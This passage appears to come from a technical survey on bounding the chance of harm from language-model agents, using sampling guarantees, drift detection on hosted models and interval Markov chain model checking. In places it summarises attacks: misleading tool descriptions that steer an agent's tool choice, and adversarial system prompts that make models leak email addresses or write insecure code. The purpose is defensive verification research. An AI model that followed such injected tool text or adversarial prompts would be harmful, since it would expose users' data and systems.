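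That comparison exaggerates the effect, because one figure is for a single choice and the other is for ten correct choices in a row. For Llama 3.1 8B, the upper bound still dropped a lot after a single round, from 0.81 without added tools to 0.50 with them. The test closest to a safety requirement was whether the agent would avoid tools with administrator rights that the user didn't have. The upper bound for that test was 0.77 after one round and 0.65 after ten.

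These are upper bounds on success, so they can prove that an agent is fragile but not that it is safe. The experiment mainly varied the text of the tools. It also used five paraphrases of each request, but didn't measure their effect separately. Neither this work nor the synonym test gives the prompt range of an agent's actions over harmless rewordings, so an operator has to measure it for each agent.

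### Drawing prompts from a defined source

A tester can't list every wording of a prompt, but can define a source of prompts and draw from it at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this. A Lumos program stores the pieces of a scenario as points in a graph and links those that belong together. It then picks part of the graph at random and fills in a template with it. To test long conversations, for example, the points are questions and the links join questions with similar meanings, so a random path gives a coherent conversation. For the disk agent, the pieces could be folder names, log messages and ways of phrasing the job. Each draw is independent, so the tester can count bad outcomes and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for their probability.

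With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL has at most a 10% chance of answering safely when a car is turning right in the rain. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER, the search through likely replies described earlier, and found that Qwen3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under adversarial prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to sources of prompts for five models. For each task, they paired 32 or 50 basic requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts per request, then drew 300 pairs. With 95% confidence, at least this share of each source is risky, by the same 10% threshold as before:

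| Task | Lower bound on the share of risky prompts |
|---|---|
| Leaking email addresses | 42% for every model |
| Writing insecure code | 27% for every model, 46% for Llama 3.3 70B |
| Writing toxic text | 14% for Qwen3 4B, 26% for Qwen3 30B, 83–90% for the other three |

The bounds are one-sided because prompts the search left undecided count as not risky. In a safety argument, they have to count as risky instead. For Qwen3 4B on code, the search proved 103 prompts risky and 54 safe and left 143 undecided, so the true share of risky prompts could be between about 29% and 86%.

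These results concern single replies. For an agent that makes many decisions, we have to work out how the variation between prompts affects the final probability of harm, and there are two ways to do this.

### Taking the prompt range in every state

The tester can sample many wordings for each state, compute each action's interval under every wording, and keep the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. The result is an ordinary interval Markov chain whose worst case covers every mixture of the sampled wordings, even if the choice of wording depends on what happened earlier in the run.

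This generality makes the bound looser. Suppose the disk agent deletes with probability 0.002 and finishes with probability 0.098 under one wording, and deletes with probability 0.001 and finishes with probability 0.049 under another. The chance of a deletion per job is 0.02 under either wording. But the ranges also allow the higher deletion probability to occur with the lower finishing probability, a combination that no wording produces, and this gives a chance of 0.002/0.051, or about 0.039.

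A new wording's probabilities can also fall outside the ranges. For the disk agent, the ends that matter are the highest deletion probability and the lowest finishing probability. If the tester knows each wording's probabilities exactly, 473 independent wordings are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of wordings from the same source fall beyond either end. With 100 such states, the tester must divide the 5% chance of error among them, and each state needs about 1,000 wordings.

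### Verifying one chain per prompt style

The tester can do better if the wording stays the same throughout a run. A prompt style is a fixed way of turning every state into text, with one template, one order for the facts and one phrasing of the job. The tester draws 300 styles independently, builds and solves a separate Markov chain for each, and keeps the worst of the 300 final probabilities.

With 95% confidence, at least 99% of styles from the same source have a risk no higher than this worst result. To see why, imagine ranking all the styles in the source by risk. The worst result can fall short of covering 99% of them only if all 300 draws miss the riskiest 1%, and the chance of that is at most

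$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A chain with a million states needs the same number of styles as a chain with ten, because the argument uses only the 300 final probabilities. The larger chain does take longer to solve. Each chain contains only probabilities that occur together, so this approach also excludes the combinations that loosened the state-by-state ranges.

This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, an optimisation method that solves a problem using a random sample of its constraints, then bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. The required sample grows with the number of quantities being fitted. Here the tester fits only one number, the final bound, so 299 styles would be enough. Fitting both ends of a range takes the 473 wordings mentioned above.

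A guarantee for 99% of styles leaves the other 1% with no limit on the chance of harm. If the worst result among the tested styles is 0.005 and each job gets a randomly drawn style, the overall chance of harm could be as high as 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01, or about 0.015. That exceeds the required limit of 0.01, even though every tested style met it easily. Covering 99.9% of styles requires testing about 3,000 of them and lowers the upper bound to about 0.006.

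### When each result is itself uncertain

The calculation assumes that the tester knows each style's risk exactly. This is realistic for an agent that answers with one token from a short list, because one forward pass gives all the action probabilities for a given state and style. Covering 100 states and 300 styles takes only 30,000 forward passes.

If the probabilities come from samples, the upper bound on each style's risk may be wrong. The simplest remedy is to split the permitted error of 5% equally between the choice of styles and the bounds within them. Covering 99% of styles then takes 368 sampled styles instead of 299. The probability that any one style's bound is wrong can be at most 0.025/368, or about 0.00007, which the tester must divide again among the states. Suppose a model has 100 states with one unsafe action in each, and the tester wants to show that each unsafe action has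 a probability of at most 0.001. That takes about 14,200 replies without an unsafe action in every state under every style, or over 500 million replies in all.

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) combines the two errors less wastefully. There, the policy is fixed and the environment varies, as when a drone must reach its goal in different winds. Each sampled environment is known only from recorded flights, so it is represented by an interval model that contains the true one with probability $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.0001$ and 300 environments, the probability that all 300 models are correct is about 0.97, too low for a final confidence of 99%. The theorem therefore allows a few models to be wrong. Since nobody knows which ones, it treats that number of environments as if they had been left out of the sample, which slightly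 raises the share of new environments in which the policy may do worse than the bound. The proof uses only independent draws and a bound on each result, so it also applies when the prompt varies and the environment is fixed.

The experiments covered six standard problems, with up to a million recorded runs in each environment. In five of them, Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 environments to train a policy and another 300 to certify it. For the drone, the certified chance of success was 0.710, and the policy's true lowest chance of success in the certification environments was 0.711. By the theorem, we can be 99% confident that the chance of success falls below 0.710 in at most 2.7% of new environments. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it did so in 0.3%. The sixth problem, a network protocol, had only 150 environments for certification, so its limit was weaker, at 5.5%.

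Across all six problems, the observed share was between 0.2% and 0.5%. In any problem of this kind, a new draw is worse than all 300 earlier draws with an average probability of 1/301, or 0.33%. The theorem's limit is higher because it allows for an unlucky sample and for errors within each environment, so the low observed share doesn't mean that the theorem is too cautious.

A second theorem lets the tester discard some of the worst results, but doing so weakens the coverage. Discarding five of 300 raises the limit from 2.7% to 5.2%, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. The tester has to choose how many to discard before seeing the results. For an agent that can delete files, discarding the worst styles is rarely wise, because those are the ones the operator should read first.

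Training and certification need separate prompts too. An engineer who rewrites the template until it does well on 300 styles can't use the same 300 to certify it. The styles must also be drawn independently. If a language model writes 300 paraphrases of one sentence, they support a claim only about that model's paraphrases of that sentence, which may poorly represent what users write.

### When the wording changes during a run

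Verification by style fails if the wording changes between steps, for instance because each prompt includes a fresh log message. A run can then combine a wording that makes the agent reluctant to finish with another that makes it eager to delete, although no single style does both. State-by-state ranges allow for such runs, but the wordings outside the ranges accumulate. If 1% of wordings fall outside and the agent draws a new one at each of 20 steps, a run leaves the ranges with probability

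$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

The final bound has to include this 0.18 because nothing is known about how the agent behaves after a wording outside the ranges. A worst case of 0.005 within the ranges becomes a bound of about 0.19. Lowering the 0.18 to 0.002 requires that at most 0.01% of wordings fall outside the ranges. With 100 states and two range ends in each, this takes about 100,000 wordings per state.

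The calculation is simpler if every wording is an independent draw from a known source. The agent's probability of an action in a state is then the average over wordings. The tester can draw a new wording for each sampled reply, count the actions, and compute an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval. Dangerous wordings contribute according to how often they occur, so no extra term is needed. But this is wrong if the wording persists. If 1% of users write in a way that always triggers a deletion, those users lose a file on every job, even though the average probability is 0.01.

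In practice, prompts often combine a user's style, which lasts for the whole job, with log messages that change at each step. The tester can then draw 300 user styles and, for each one, use either the average or the range of the action probabilities across log messages.

An attacker's wording isn't drawn from a fixed source, so neither sampling guarantee covers it. Wadhwa and colleagues used adversarial prompts from a fixed collection, but an attacker can write prompts outside it. An attacker can also gain by adapting to the agent. In the tool-selection experiment, the upper bound on success was 0.20 when the generator of misleading tools took the agent's previous choice into account, compared with 0.37 for the same number of attempts without that feedback. Yeon and colleagues point out that a stronger generator might lower the bound further. Where an attacker can write part of the prompt,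 the operator has to keep that text from influencing the decision or assume the worst available action in the affected states.

### Changes to a hosted model

These guarantees hold for the model that the tester queried. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the ways a hosted model can change: fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, replacement by a smaller model trained on its outputs, storing the weights with fewer bits, or a new system prompt. The model's name may stay the same throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from substituting one model for another. Methods for recognising a substituted model work well, and one tells 42 versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight questions. But they average out the small variations within a model that a verifier needs to detect.

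A change of model version can affect whether the parser can read the output, as well as which actions the model chooses. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task required Python and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. An agent's parser might fail to read either. In the same comparison, Sonnet 4 passed all the tests for a database function one day and failed one of them the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure changed silently, but a model that samples its output can pass a test one day and fail it the next without having changed.

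*RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions of an agent choose different outcomes. If the agent always answers a given request the same way, a value above zero means it has changed. But the disk agent samples its actions, so two replies from the same version differ with a probability of 0.18. A tester should therefore compare the two versions' action probabilities, not individual replies.

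### Detecting a change

Log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities, reveal a change much faster than sampled replies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They average each token's values before and after a given moment, then take the mean absolute difference between the two averages. In tests on five small open models, this detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less, were harder to detect. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text of replies.

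The researchers then monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models, or 0.86 per model per year. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

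These figures probably miss smaller changes. To avoid false alarms, the monitoring rule required a mean difference of at least 1.0 between one 24-hour window and the next, far above the window's usual variation. A difference of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7. If every listed token became twice or half as likely, the difference would be 0.69, too small to trigger the rule. The rule also detects larger changes sooner. A difference of 2.0 passes the threshold after about 12 hours, when half of the newer window comes from the changed model, while a difference of just over 1.0 takes almost a full day.

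The method also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable models on the OpenRouter service returned. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that needs only text. It sends a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence in e-values, which let the tester stop at any time. E-values work like the bets behind the confidence sequences in the previous section.

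A general alarm of this kind doesn't show whether the probability of a deletion has changed. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared two measures of how far hosted models depart from a reference, one based on average differences and one on extreme differences. Neither was closely related to accuracy on a test of science questions, but large extreme differences coincided with falling success on long command-line tasks. This is only an association, but it suggests that a monitor for agents should track more than averages.

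Measuring the deletion probability directly is slow. Suppose it doubles from 0.002 to 0.004, and the tester bets after every reply that it is now 0.004 rather than at most 0.002. If the tester raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20 times its initial value, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, detecting the change takes about 3,900 replies on average. If those replies were the agent's real decisions, it would have deleted about 15 files that had no backup before the alarm. The tester should therefore use test prompts whose replies nobody executes, or read the probabilities from the logits. A tester who starts betting long before the change also loses most of the stake before it happens, and so has to restart the bets regularly and accept an occasional false alarm.

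### Updating the intervals

After a change, the tester can throw away the old data and start again, or let new observations correct the old intervals. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a rule for the second option. Each interval has a low and a high weight, measured in imaginary observations. If $k$ of $N$ new replies contain the action, each end $e$ of its interval becomes

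$$e' = \frac{n\,e + k}{n+N},$$

where $n$ is normally the high weight. If the new frequency lies outside the interval, the rule uses the low weight for the end that it has passed, so that end moves further.

The disk agent's interval for deletion in the previous section was [0.0010, 0.0034]. With weights of 1,000 and 9,000, it narrows slightly to [0.0011, 0.0033] if 1,000 new replies include two deletions, and widens to [0.0019, 0.0067] if they include ten. The widening is a useful warning, but the new interval still excludes the observed frequency of 0.01. Another 1,000 replies with ten deletions raise the upper end only to 0.0078. The rule is meant for learning quickly from little data and doesn't guarantee that the interval contains the true probability. Schnitzer and colleagues accept interval rules without such a guarantee for training a policy, but not for certifying it.

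Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, learns the whole model while the agent runs. The program records the agent's tool calls as transitions between states the developer has defined, updates a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies, and regularly passes it to Storm. If a probability computed by Storm crosses a threshold, the program can alert a person or run a response the developer has prepared. In the paper's example, after forming a hypothesis, an agent that repairs software searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. By contrast, Wang and colleagues learn ProbGuard's chain before deployment and don't update it while the monitor runs.

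AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and its probabilities have no error bounds. Its frequencies cover the whole record, so they also lag when the agent's behavior changes. With 18 deletions in 9,000 old decisions and ten in 1,000 new ones, the estimate is 0.0028, while the agent now deletes at a rate of about 0.01. AgentGuard's queries also compute the maximum probability over a decision process, in which the model checker chooses the actions. The answer for "will the repair succeed" therefore assumes the best available choices and ignores the observed frequencies of 75% and 25%. To predict what this agent will do, AgentGuard would have to put those frequencies into the model and check the resulting Markov chain.

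### Between a change and its detection

After the model changes, and until someone notices, the tester is relying on old intervals that may not hold for the new model. If the tester knew that the change had moved at most a share $\tau$ of the probability in any state from some actions to others, the risk over $k$ steps would rise by at most $k\tau$. Keeping that bound to 0.001 over 20 steps would require a $\tau$ of at most 0.00005, and the lack of an alarm from a monitor is far from enough evidence that the change was that small.

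Bounds that don't depend on the model's probabilities still hold when the prompts change or the model drifts. A filter that forbids deleting any file without a backup, as in the approach of Baheri and Wei, blocks such a deletion whichever model proposes it. A separate approval model also keeps its guarantee if the operator runs it on fixed weights. A runtime monitor is a weaker substitute for the filter or the approval model because, as Dantas and colleagues note, its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

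The operator can also limit the time the agent spends in this unprotected period. If the model changes 0.86 times per year, the monitor finds each change within a day, and the operator stops the agent at once, an undetected change is in force at most 0.24% of the time. Even if every job in that period caused harm, the average chance of harm over the year would rise by only about 0.0024. With a weekly check, the rise could reach 0.016, which is more than the whole limit of 0.01. These figures assume a steady workload and leave out changes too small for the monitor to find. Running the agent on stored weights avoids most of the problem, because the model then changes only when the operator changes it, and the operator can verify the agent again first.

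## Building and solving the interval model

The verifier now has a probability interval for every action in every state, and needs the highest chance of harm that these intervals jointly allow. The verifier first combines the intervals into an interval Markov chain. A model checker then computes this maximum by finding, for every state, the probabilities within the intervals that make harm most likely.

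### What the intervals allow

An interval Markov chain has a finite set of states, an initial state, and a lower bound $\underline P(s,s')$ and upper bound $\overline P(s,s')$ on the probability of moving from each state $s$ to each state $s'$. In every state, nature may pick any distribution that respects these bounds. At least one such distribution exists exactly when each lower bound is no higher than its upper bound and

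$$\sum_{s'} \underline P(s,s') \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_{s'} \overline P(s,s').$$

Suppose the disk agent's probability of deleting a file that has no backup is in [0.001, 0.004], its probability of finishing is in [0.08, 0.12], and its probability of continuing is in [0.85, 0.95]. The lower bounds add up to 0.931 and the upper bounds to 1.074. The condition holds because 1 lies between these sums.

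If this condition fails, at least one interval must be wrong. For example, if a tester kept the old intervals for deleting and finishing but measured continuing again and got [0.80, 0.86], the upper ends would add up to only 0.984, although the agent's probabilities must add up to 1. The provider may have changed the model between the two measurements.

Some values inside an interval may be impossible even when the condition holds. The disk agent can't continue with probability 0.95, because deleting and finishing have a combined probability of at least 0.081, which leaves at most 0.919 for continuing.

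### Actions in one layer, effects in the next

The measured intervals belong to actions, while a chain moves between states. One could multiply each action's interval by the probability that the action leads to a given state, then add up the results. This is valid but loses information. Suppose an agent picks action $a$ with a probability in [0.2, 0.4] and otherwise picks $b$, so $b$ has the interval [0.6, 0.8]. Harm follows $a$ with probability 0.5 and $b$ with probability 0.1. If $p$ is the probability of $a$, the chance of harm is

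$$0.5\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.4\,p,$$

which lies between 0.18 and 0.26. Multiplying out the intervals gives a lower end of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 and an upper end of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. To reach 0.28, the agent would have to pick $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ with probability 0.8 in the same decision.

The remedy is to split each decision into two steps. From a state $s$, the chain first moves to an intermediate state $(s,a)$, which records that the agent has picked action $a$. The intervals apply to this move. The chain then moves from $(s,a)$ to the next state with the environment's probabilities. Nature now has to pick an actual probability distribution over the actions before any effects follow, and the range of harm is exactly [0.18, 0.26].

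If the environment's probabilities are also uncertain, they get their own intervals in the second layer. Suppose the probability of harm is in [0.4, 0.5] after $a$ and in [0.1, 0.2] after $b$. The worst case is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, whereas multiplying out gives 0.36. The two-layer result is still exact if the environment's uncertainty after one action is independent of its uncertainty after another.

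The extra layer adds one intermediate state for each available action in each state. Each decision then takes two moves, so a limit of 20 decisions becomes a limit of 40 moves in the query.

Multiplying intervals is harder to avoid when two uncertain things happen at once. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) studies models whose parts change independently in the same step. In its worked example, restated here in terms of agents, one agent acts with a probability in [0.2, 0.6] and a second with a probability in [0.1, 0.3]. The multiplied intervals allow the probability that both act to be as high as 0.18 and, at the same time, the probability that only the second acts to be as high as 0.24. The second agent would then act with probability 0.42, although its upper bound is 0.3.

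PRISM's modelling language multiplies intervals in this way when an engineer builds a model from separate modules. On seven standard problems with intervals of ±0.025 around each probability, Schnitzer and colleagues found that this made the results 8–36% worse than the exact ones. In a model of aircraft avoiding a collision, the guaranteed value was 0.65 instead of 0.73. The calculation with multiplied intervals took 6 seconds, while the exact one took 2,536 seconds because it went through every combination of extreme distributions.

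Their solution keeps the two original probabilities $p$ and $q$ as unknowns and limits each product $h = pq$ with four linear inequalities. One of them comes from the fact that $p$ and $q$ can't be below their lower bounds:

$$(p-\underline p)(q-\underline q)\ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h \ge \underline p\,q + \underline q\,p - \underline p\,\underline q.$$

These are called McCormick envelopes. They gave the exact value in all seven problems, to the precision reported, and took 44 seconds for the aircraft problem. For two agents, a verifier could also put the second agent's choice in a layer after the first's. Nature could then adjust the second agent's probabilities to what the first had just done. This would give nature slightly too much freedom, but the bound would remain valid and 0.42 would be impossible.

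### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

Robust value iteration computes the worst case one step at a time, using the formula from the argument about histories. With the two layers written separately, it is

$$W_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} Tr(s,a,s')\,V_k(s'), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{p}\ \sum_a p(a)\,W_k(s,a).$$

$V_k(s)$ is the same worst-case chance as before, and $W_k(s,a)$ is that chance once the agent has picked $a$ and $k$ decisions remain.

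The maximum over $p$ ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a short procedure finds the best one for nature:

1. Give every action its lower bound, and note how much probability is left over.
2. Sort the actions from the most dangerous to the least, by $W_k(s,a)$.
3. Go down the list and raise each action to its upper bound until the leftover probability runs out.

In the disk example, the lower bounds leave 0.069 to distribute. Deleting is the most dangerous action, with a value of 1, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 uses 0.003. Continuing comes next, because it might lead to a deletion later. It takes the remaining 0.066 and rises from 0.85 to 0.916. Finishing is harmless and stays at 0.08. The calculation in the working state is therefore

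$$V_{k+1} = 0.004 + 0.916\,V_k,$$

which gives 0.004, 0.0077 and 0.0110 for the first three steps and approaches 0.004/0.084, or about 0.0476.

Sorting the actions from least to most dangerous gives the lowest chance of harm. The probability of finishing then rises to 0.12, continuing gets 0.879 and deleting stays at 0.001. The chance that the agent eventually deletes is 0.001/0.121, or about 0.0083. The intervals therefore allow any chance from 0.0083 to 0.0476, so the verifier can't determine whether the agent meets its limit of 0.01. Stopping the agent after two decisions would guarantee that it meets the limit, since the worst case is then 0.0077.

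To see why sorting works, suppose a distribution gives a dangerous action less than its upper bound and a safer action more than its lower bound. Moving a little probability from the safer action to the more dangerous one would raise the total, so the distribution isn't the worst. The order can change as the values change, so the program has to sort again in every round.

The procedure is even simpler when the intervals come from a partial search of the model's outputs. Each action's lower bound is the probability found for it so far, so the probability left to assign is exactly the unexplored mass. In the worst case, all of it goes to the most dangerous action.

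Sorting also avoids trying every extreme distribution. In an extreme distribution, every action except at most one has a probability at an end of its interval. Some worst distribution is extreme, so a program could find it by trying them all, but there can be exponentially many. For 21 actions, each with the interval [1/42, 3/42], there are 3,879,876. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example, but its printed denominators are too small and would leave only 21 extreme distributions. Sorting $n$ actions takes on the order of $n \log n$ operations, so 21 actions take almost no time.

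The same paper describes an alternative to stepping forward one decision at a time. The program fixes a distribution for nature in every state, solves the resulting ordinary model exactly, sorts again using the new values, and repeats until the values stop improving. If the program starts the disk example with probabilities of 0.002, 0.098 and 0.90 for deleting, finishing and continuing, the first solution is 0.02. Sorting then gives the distribution found above, the second solution is 0.0476, and another sort changes nothing. On a model with 1,600 states, this method settled after about five rounds. Each round takes longer than a round of value iteration, so the total time was similar. Rounding can make the program alternate forever between two nearly equal solutions, so its stopping rule must allow for this.

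### When a lower bound is zero

In the sampling section's example, a tester never saw the agent finish, and the worst case rose to 1. The same happens here if the interval for finishing becomes [0, 0.12] and the one for continuing becomes [0.85, 1], while deletion stays at [0.001, 0.004]. Nature then sets finishing to 0, deleting to 0.004 and continuing to 0.996, which raises the worst-case probability of a deletion from 0.0476 to 1.

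Within 20 decisions, the worst case is $1 - 0.996^{20}$, or about 0.077, compared with 0.039 under the original intervals. Removing the lower bound for finishing therefore roughly doubles the 20-decision result but makes the result for unlimited decisions useless.

Knowing only that finishing has positive probability, as it does for any language model that samples without cut-offs, doesn't improve the worst-case bound. If finishing has probability $f$, the risk is $0.004/(0.004+f)$, which approaches 1 as $f$ approaches 0. This agrees with a general result that Sproston cites, that including the excluded end points of intervals changes the reachability probabilities by an arbitrarily small amount. Only a specific positive lower bound on $f$ helps, and it can't be too small. With a lower bound of 0.001, the worst-case risk is still 0.8.

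An upper bound on continuing can also limit the worst case. If the probability of continuing can't exceed 0.95, the probability of finishing must be at least 0.046, even when its lower bound is 0. The worst case is then 0.004/0.05, or 0.08. A lower bound of 0 on the unsafe action doesn't affect the worst case. If deletion had the interval [0, 0.004], the worst case would still be 0.0476, and only the best case would change, to 0.

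*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, from September 2026, divides its theory into two cases, stable and unstable models. A model is stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of 0. Nature can then change how likely each transition is, but can't remove one. All the chains that the intervals allow have the same transitions, so a program can work out which states can reach which others without using the probabilities. In an unstable model, at least one transition has a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, so nature can remove it by setting its probability to 0.

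Whether the model is stable matters most for requirements about what happens forever, such as "the agent keeps returning to a state with a fresh backup". For a stable model, the paper reduces such a requirement to an ordinary reachability question. For an unstable one, verification becomes a game between the agent and nature, and it needs a more demanding translation of the requirement into an automaton (a small machine that tracks progress towards it).

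The paper argues that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This is less reassuring for language-model agents, because the previous sections gave an interval starting at 0 to every action that never appeared in a search or a sample, since nobody could rule it out. Removing those actions would make the model stable but would also remove the rare deletions that the verifier is meant to find. Suilen and colleagues also require non-zero lower bounds in their definition, but they note that research on verification from samples offers ways around this. For an upper bound on deletions, the verifier can accept an unstable model as long as the actions that end the job have good lower bounds or the query limits the number of decisions.

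### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration approaches the unlimited worst case from below but never quite reaches it, so it needs a stopping rule. The usual rule is to stop when the values hardly change between successive rounds. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, point out that PRISM used this rule and that it does not guarantee any bound on the final error.

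Stopping an iterative calculation when its value changes little between rounds can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an agent is waiting for a slow backup and checks it every second. Each time, it deletes a file too early with probability 0.0000001, finishes properly with probability 0.0000009, and otherwise waits. The chance that it eventually deletes the file too early is 0.1. But the calculated value rises by only 0.0000001 in the first round, so a program that stops when the change is below 0.000001 would stop at once and report a risk of one in ten million. Stopping early underestimates the risk because every intermediate value is too low.

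Haddad and Monmege add a second calculation that starts from above, giving every undecided state the value 1 and applying the same formula. The true answer always lies between the two results, and the program stops when they are close enough. For the disk agent, the results after 100 rounds are 0.0476 and 0.0478, and the verifier should report the higher one.

They also use the smallest positive probability in the model to prove how fast the two results must approach each other. For the disk agent, this guarantees a gap below 0.0001 after about 9,200 rounds. The gap falls below 0.0001 after only 105 rounds, because even under nature's worst distribution the agent leaves the loop with probability 0.084 at each decision, far above the smallest probability of 0.001. A program should therefore stop when the gap is small enough instead of running for the guaranteed number of rounds.

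Zero lower bounds can keep the upper calculation from falling to the true worst case. Suppose that the disk agent must first wait for a lock. In each step it keeps waiting with a probability in [0.9, 1] and goes ahead with a probability in [0, 0.1], after which it faces its usual decisions with a worst case of 0.0476. Waiting forever harms nobody, so the worst case from the waiting state is also 0.0476. But the upper calculation starts with a value of 1 for the waiting state, so nature gives waiting a probability of 1 in every round and the value stays at 1.

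To fix this, Haddad and Monmege first search for groups of states in which nature can keep the chain forever. They merge each group into a single state and remove the option of staying there. The search takes polynomial time, even though it accounts for all the extreme distributions. In a stable interval Markov chain the problem doesn't arise, because the chain has a fixed minimum chance of leaving each loop that it can leave, and the program can identify the other loops in advance.

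The September 2026 paper uses a different fix. It multiplies the upper values by a number slightly below 1 in every round, which can make the final result slightly too low. This is safe in the paper's own setting, where the result is a guaranteed chance of success, but a verifier who used the method to compute the highest chance of harm could understate the risk.

### Choosing once or at every step

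A fixed model given a fixed prompt has the same action distribution every time the agent returns to a state, so nature should choose one distribution per state and keep it. The literature calls this static uncertainty. If log messages or earlier turns change the prompt, the distribution can differ between visits, and nature should be free to choose again each time. This is dynamic uncertainty, and robust value iteration allows for it by letting nature choose again at every step.

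The highest and lowest probabilities of ever reaching an unsafe state are the same whether the transition probabilities are fixed once or chosen again at each visit to a state. In *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints*, Bart, Delahaye and colleagues (2017) proved this for any interval Markov chain. With no limit on the number of steps, returning to a state puts the chain in exactly the same situation as before, so changing the transition probabilities between visits cannot raise the maximum or lower the minimum.

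With a step limit, fewer steps remain on the second visit to a state, and this can change which action is most dangerous. Suppose an agent can clean up by hand or with a script, and we don't know how often it picks each. Cleaning by hand takes one step. It deletes a file that has no backup with probability 0.1, and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. A script takes one step to write and another to run. It deletes a file that has no backup with probability 0.5, and otherwise the job ends.

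With three steps in total, the worst an agent can do is to clean by hand first and then use a script, which gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. With only one step left, a script would be harmless because it couldn't run in time. If nature must fix the probability $p$ of cleaning by hand in advance, the risk is

$$0.5 + 0.05\,p - 0.36\,p^2 + 0.081\,p^3.$$

This is highest at $p \approx 0.07$, where it is about 0.502. So the two versions differ by almost 0.05 with a limit of three steps. Without a limit, both give a risk of 1, since an agent that always cleans by hand will eventually delete an unbacked file.

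Robust value iteration lets nature choose a distribution at every step, including the same one every time, so its result is always a valid upper bound on the risk of a fixed agent. The bound may be somewhat too high when the query has a step limit. It is exact for the disk agent, because the same distribution is the most dangerous however many steps remain. Calculating the exact maximum when nature must keep one distribution can be much harder, since the risk over $k$ steps is a polynomial of degree up to $k$ in the unknown probabilities.

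Some programs fix nature's choice in each state. An engineer can still use them for the step-by-step question by making a separate copy of every state for each number of steps taken, so that nature's choice can depend on the step. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this construction. With 20 steps, the model becomes about 20 times as large.

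The distinction can also matter without a step limit, if the environment is uncertain and the agent adapts to it. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) cites Iyengar's 2005 results showing that the two versions agree for a policy that depends only on the current state, but can differ for one that changes over time. An agent with a transcript might learn that a tool is unreliable and stop using it. That would protect the agent if the tool's failure rate is fixed, but less well if nature can change the rate after the agent has learned it. Allowing nature to change its choice gives the more cautious bound.

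### Which questions are tractable

Deciding whether the chance of harm can exceed a limit takes polynomial time for an interval Markov chain. Sproston credits this result to Chen, Han and Kwiatkowska (2013), in *On the complexity of model checking interval-valued discrete time Markov chains*, and to another paper from the same year. The problem is easy because the uncertainty is rectangular, so the worst-case distribution can be chosen separately in each state by solving a small problem, and because any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed.

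Harder requirements can take much longer to check. PCTL, the logic from the first section, lets an engineer place one probability limit inside another, as in "with probability 0.99, the agent never enters a state from which the chance of a deletion within ten steps is above 0.001". As *Using Stochastic Comparison for Efficient Model Checking of Uncertain Markov Chains* explains, checking arbitrary PCTL formulas on interval chains is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every formula. The basic safety requirement has only one limit and avoids this difficulty.

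Dropping the rectangular assumption also makes the model harder to solve. Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a fixed policy as NP-hard in general when nature's choices in different states depend on one another. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (2026), a single shared factor can be enough to make this evaluation NP-hard if rewards depend on the next state. Intervals ignore such dependence, which keeps the calculation easy but can make the bound too high.

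### Tools and their speed

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm both implement robust value iteration for interval models. According to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), PRISM's robust value iteration handles only interval uncertainty in transition probabilities, but verifying a language-model agent requires no other kind at this stage.

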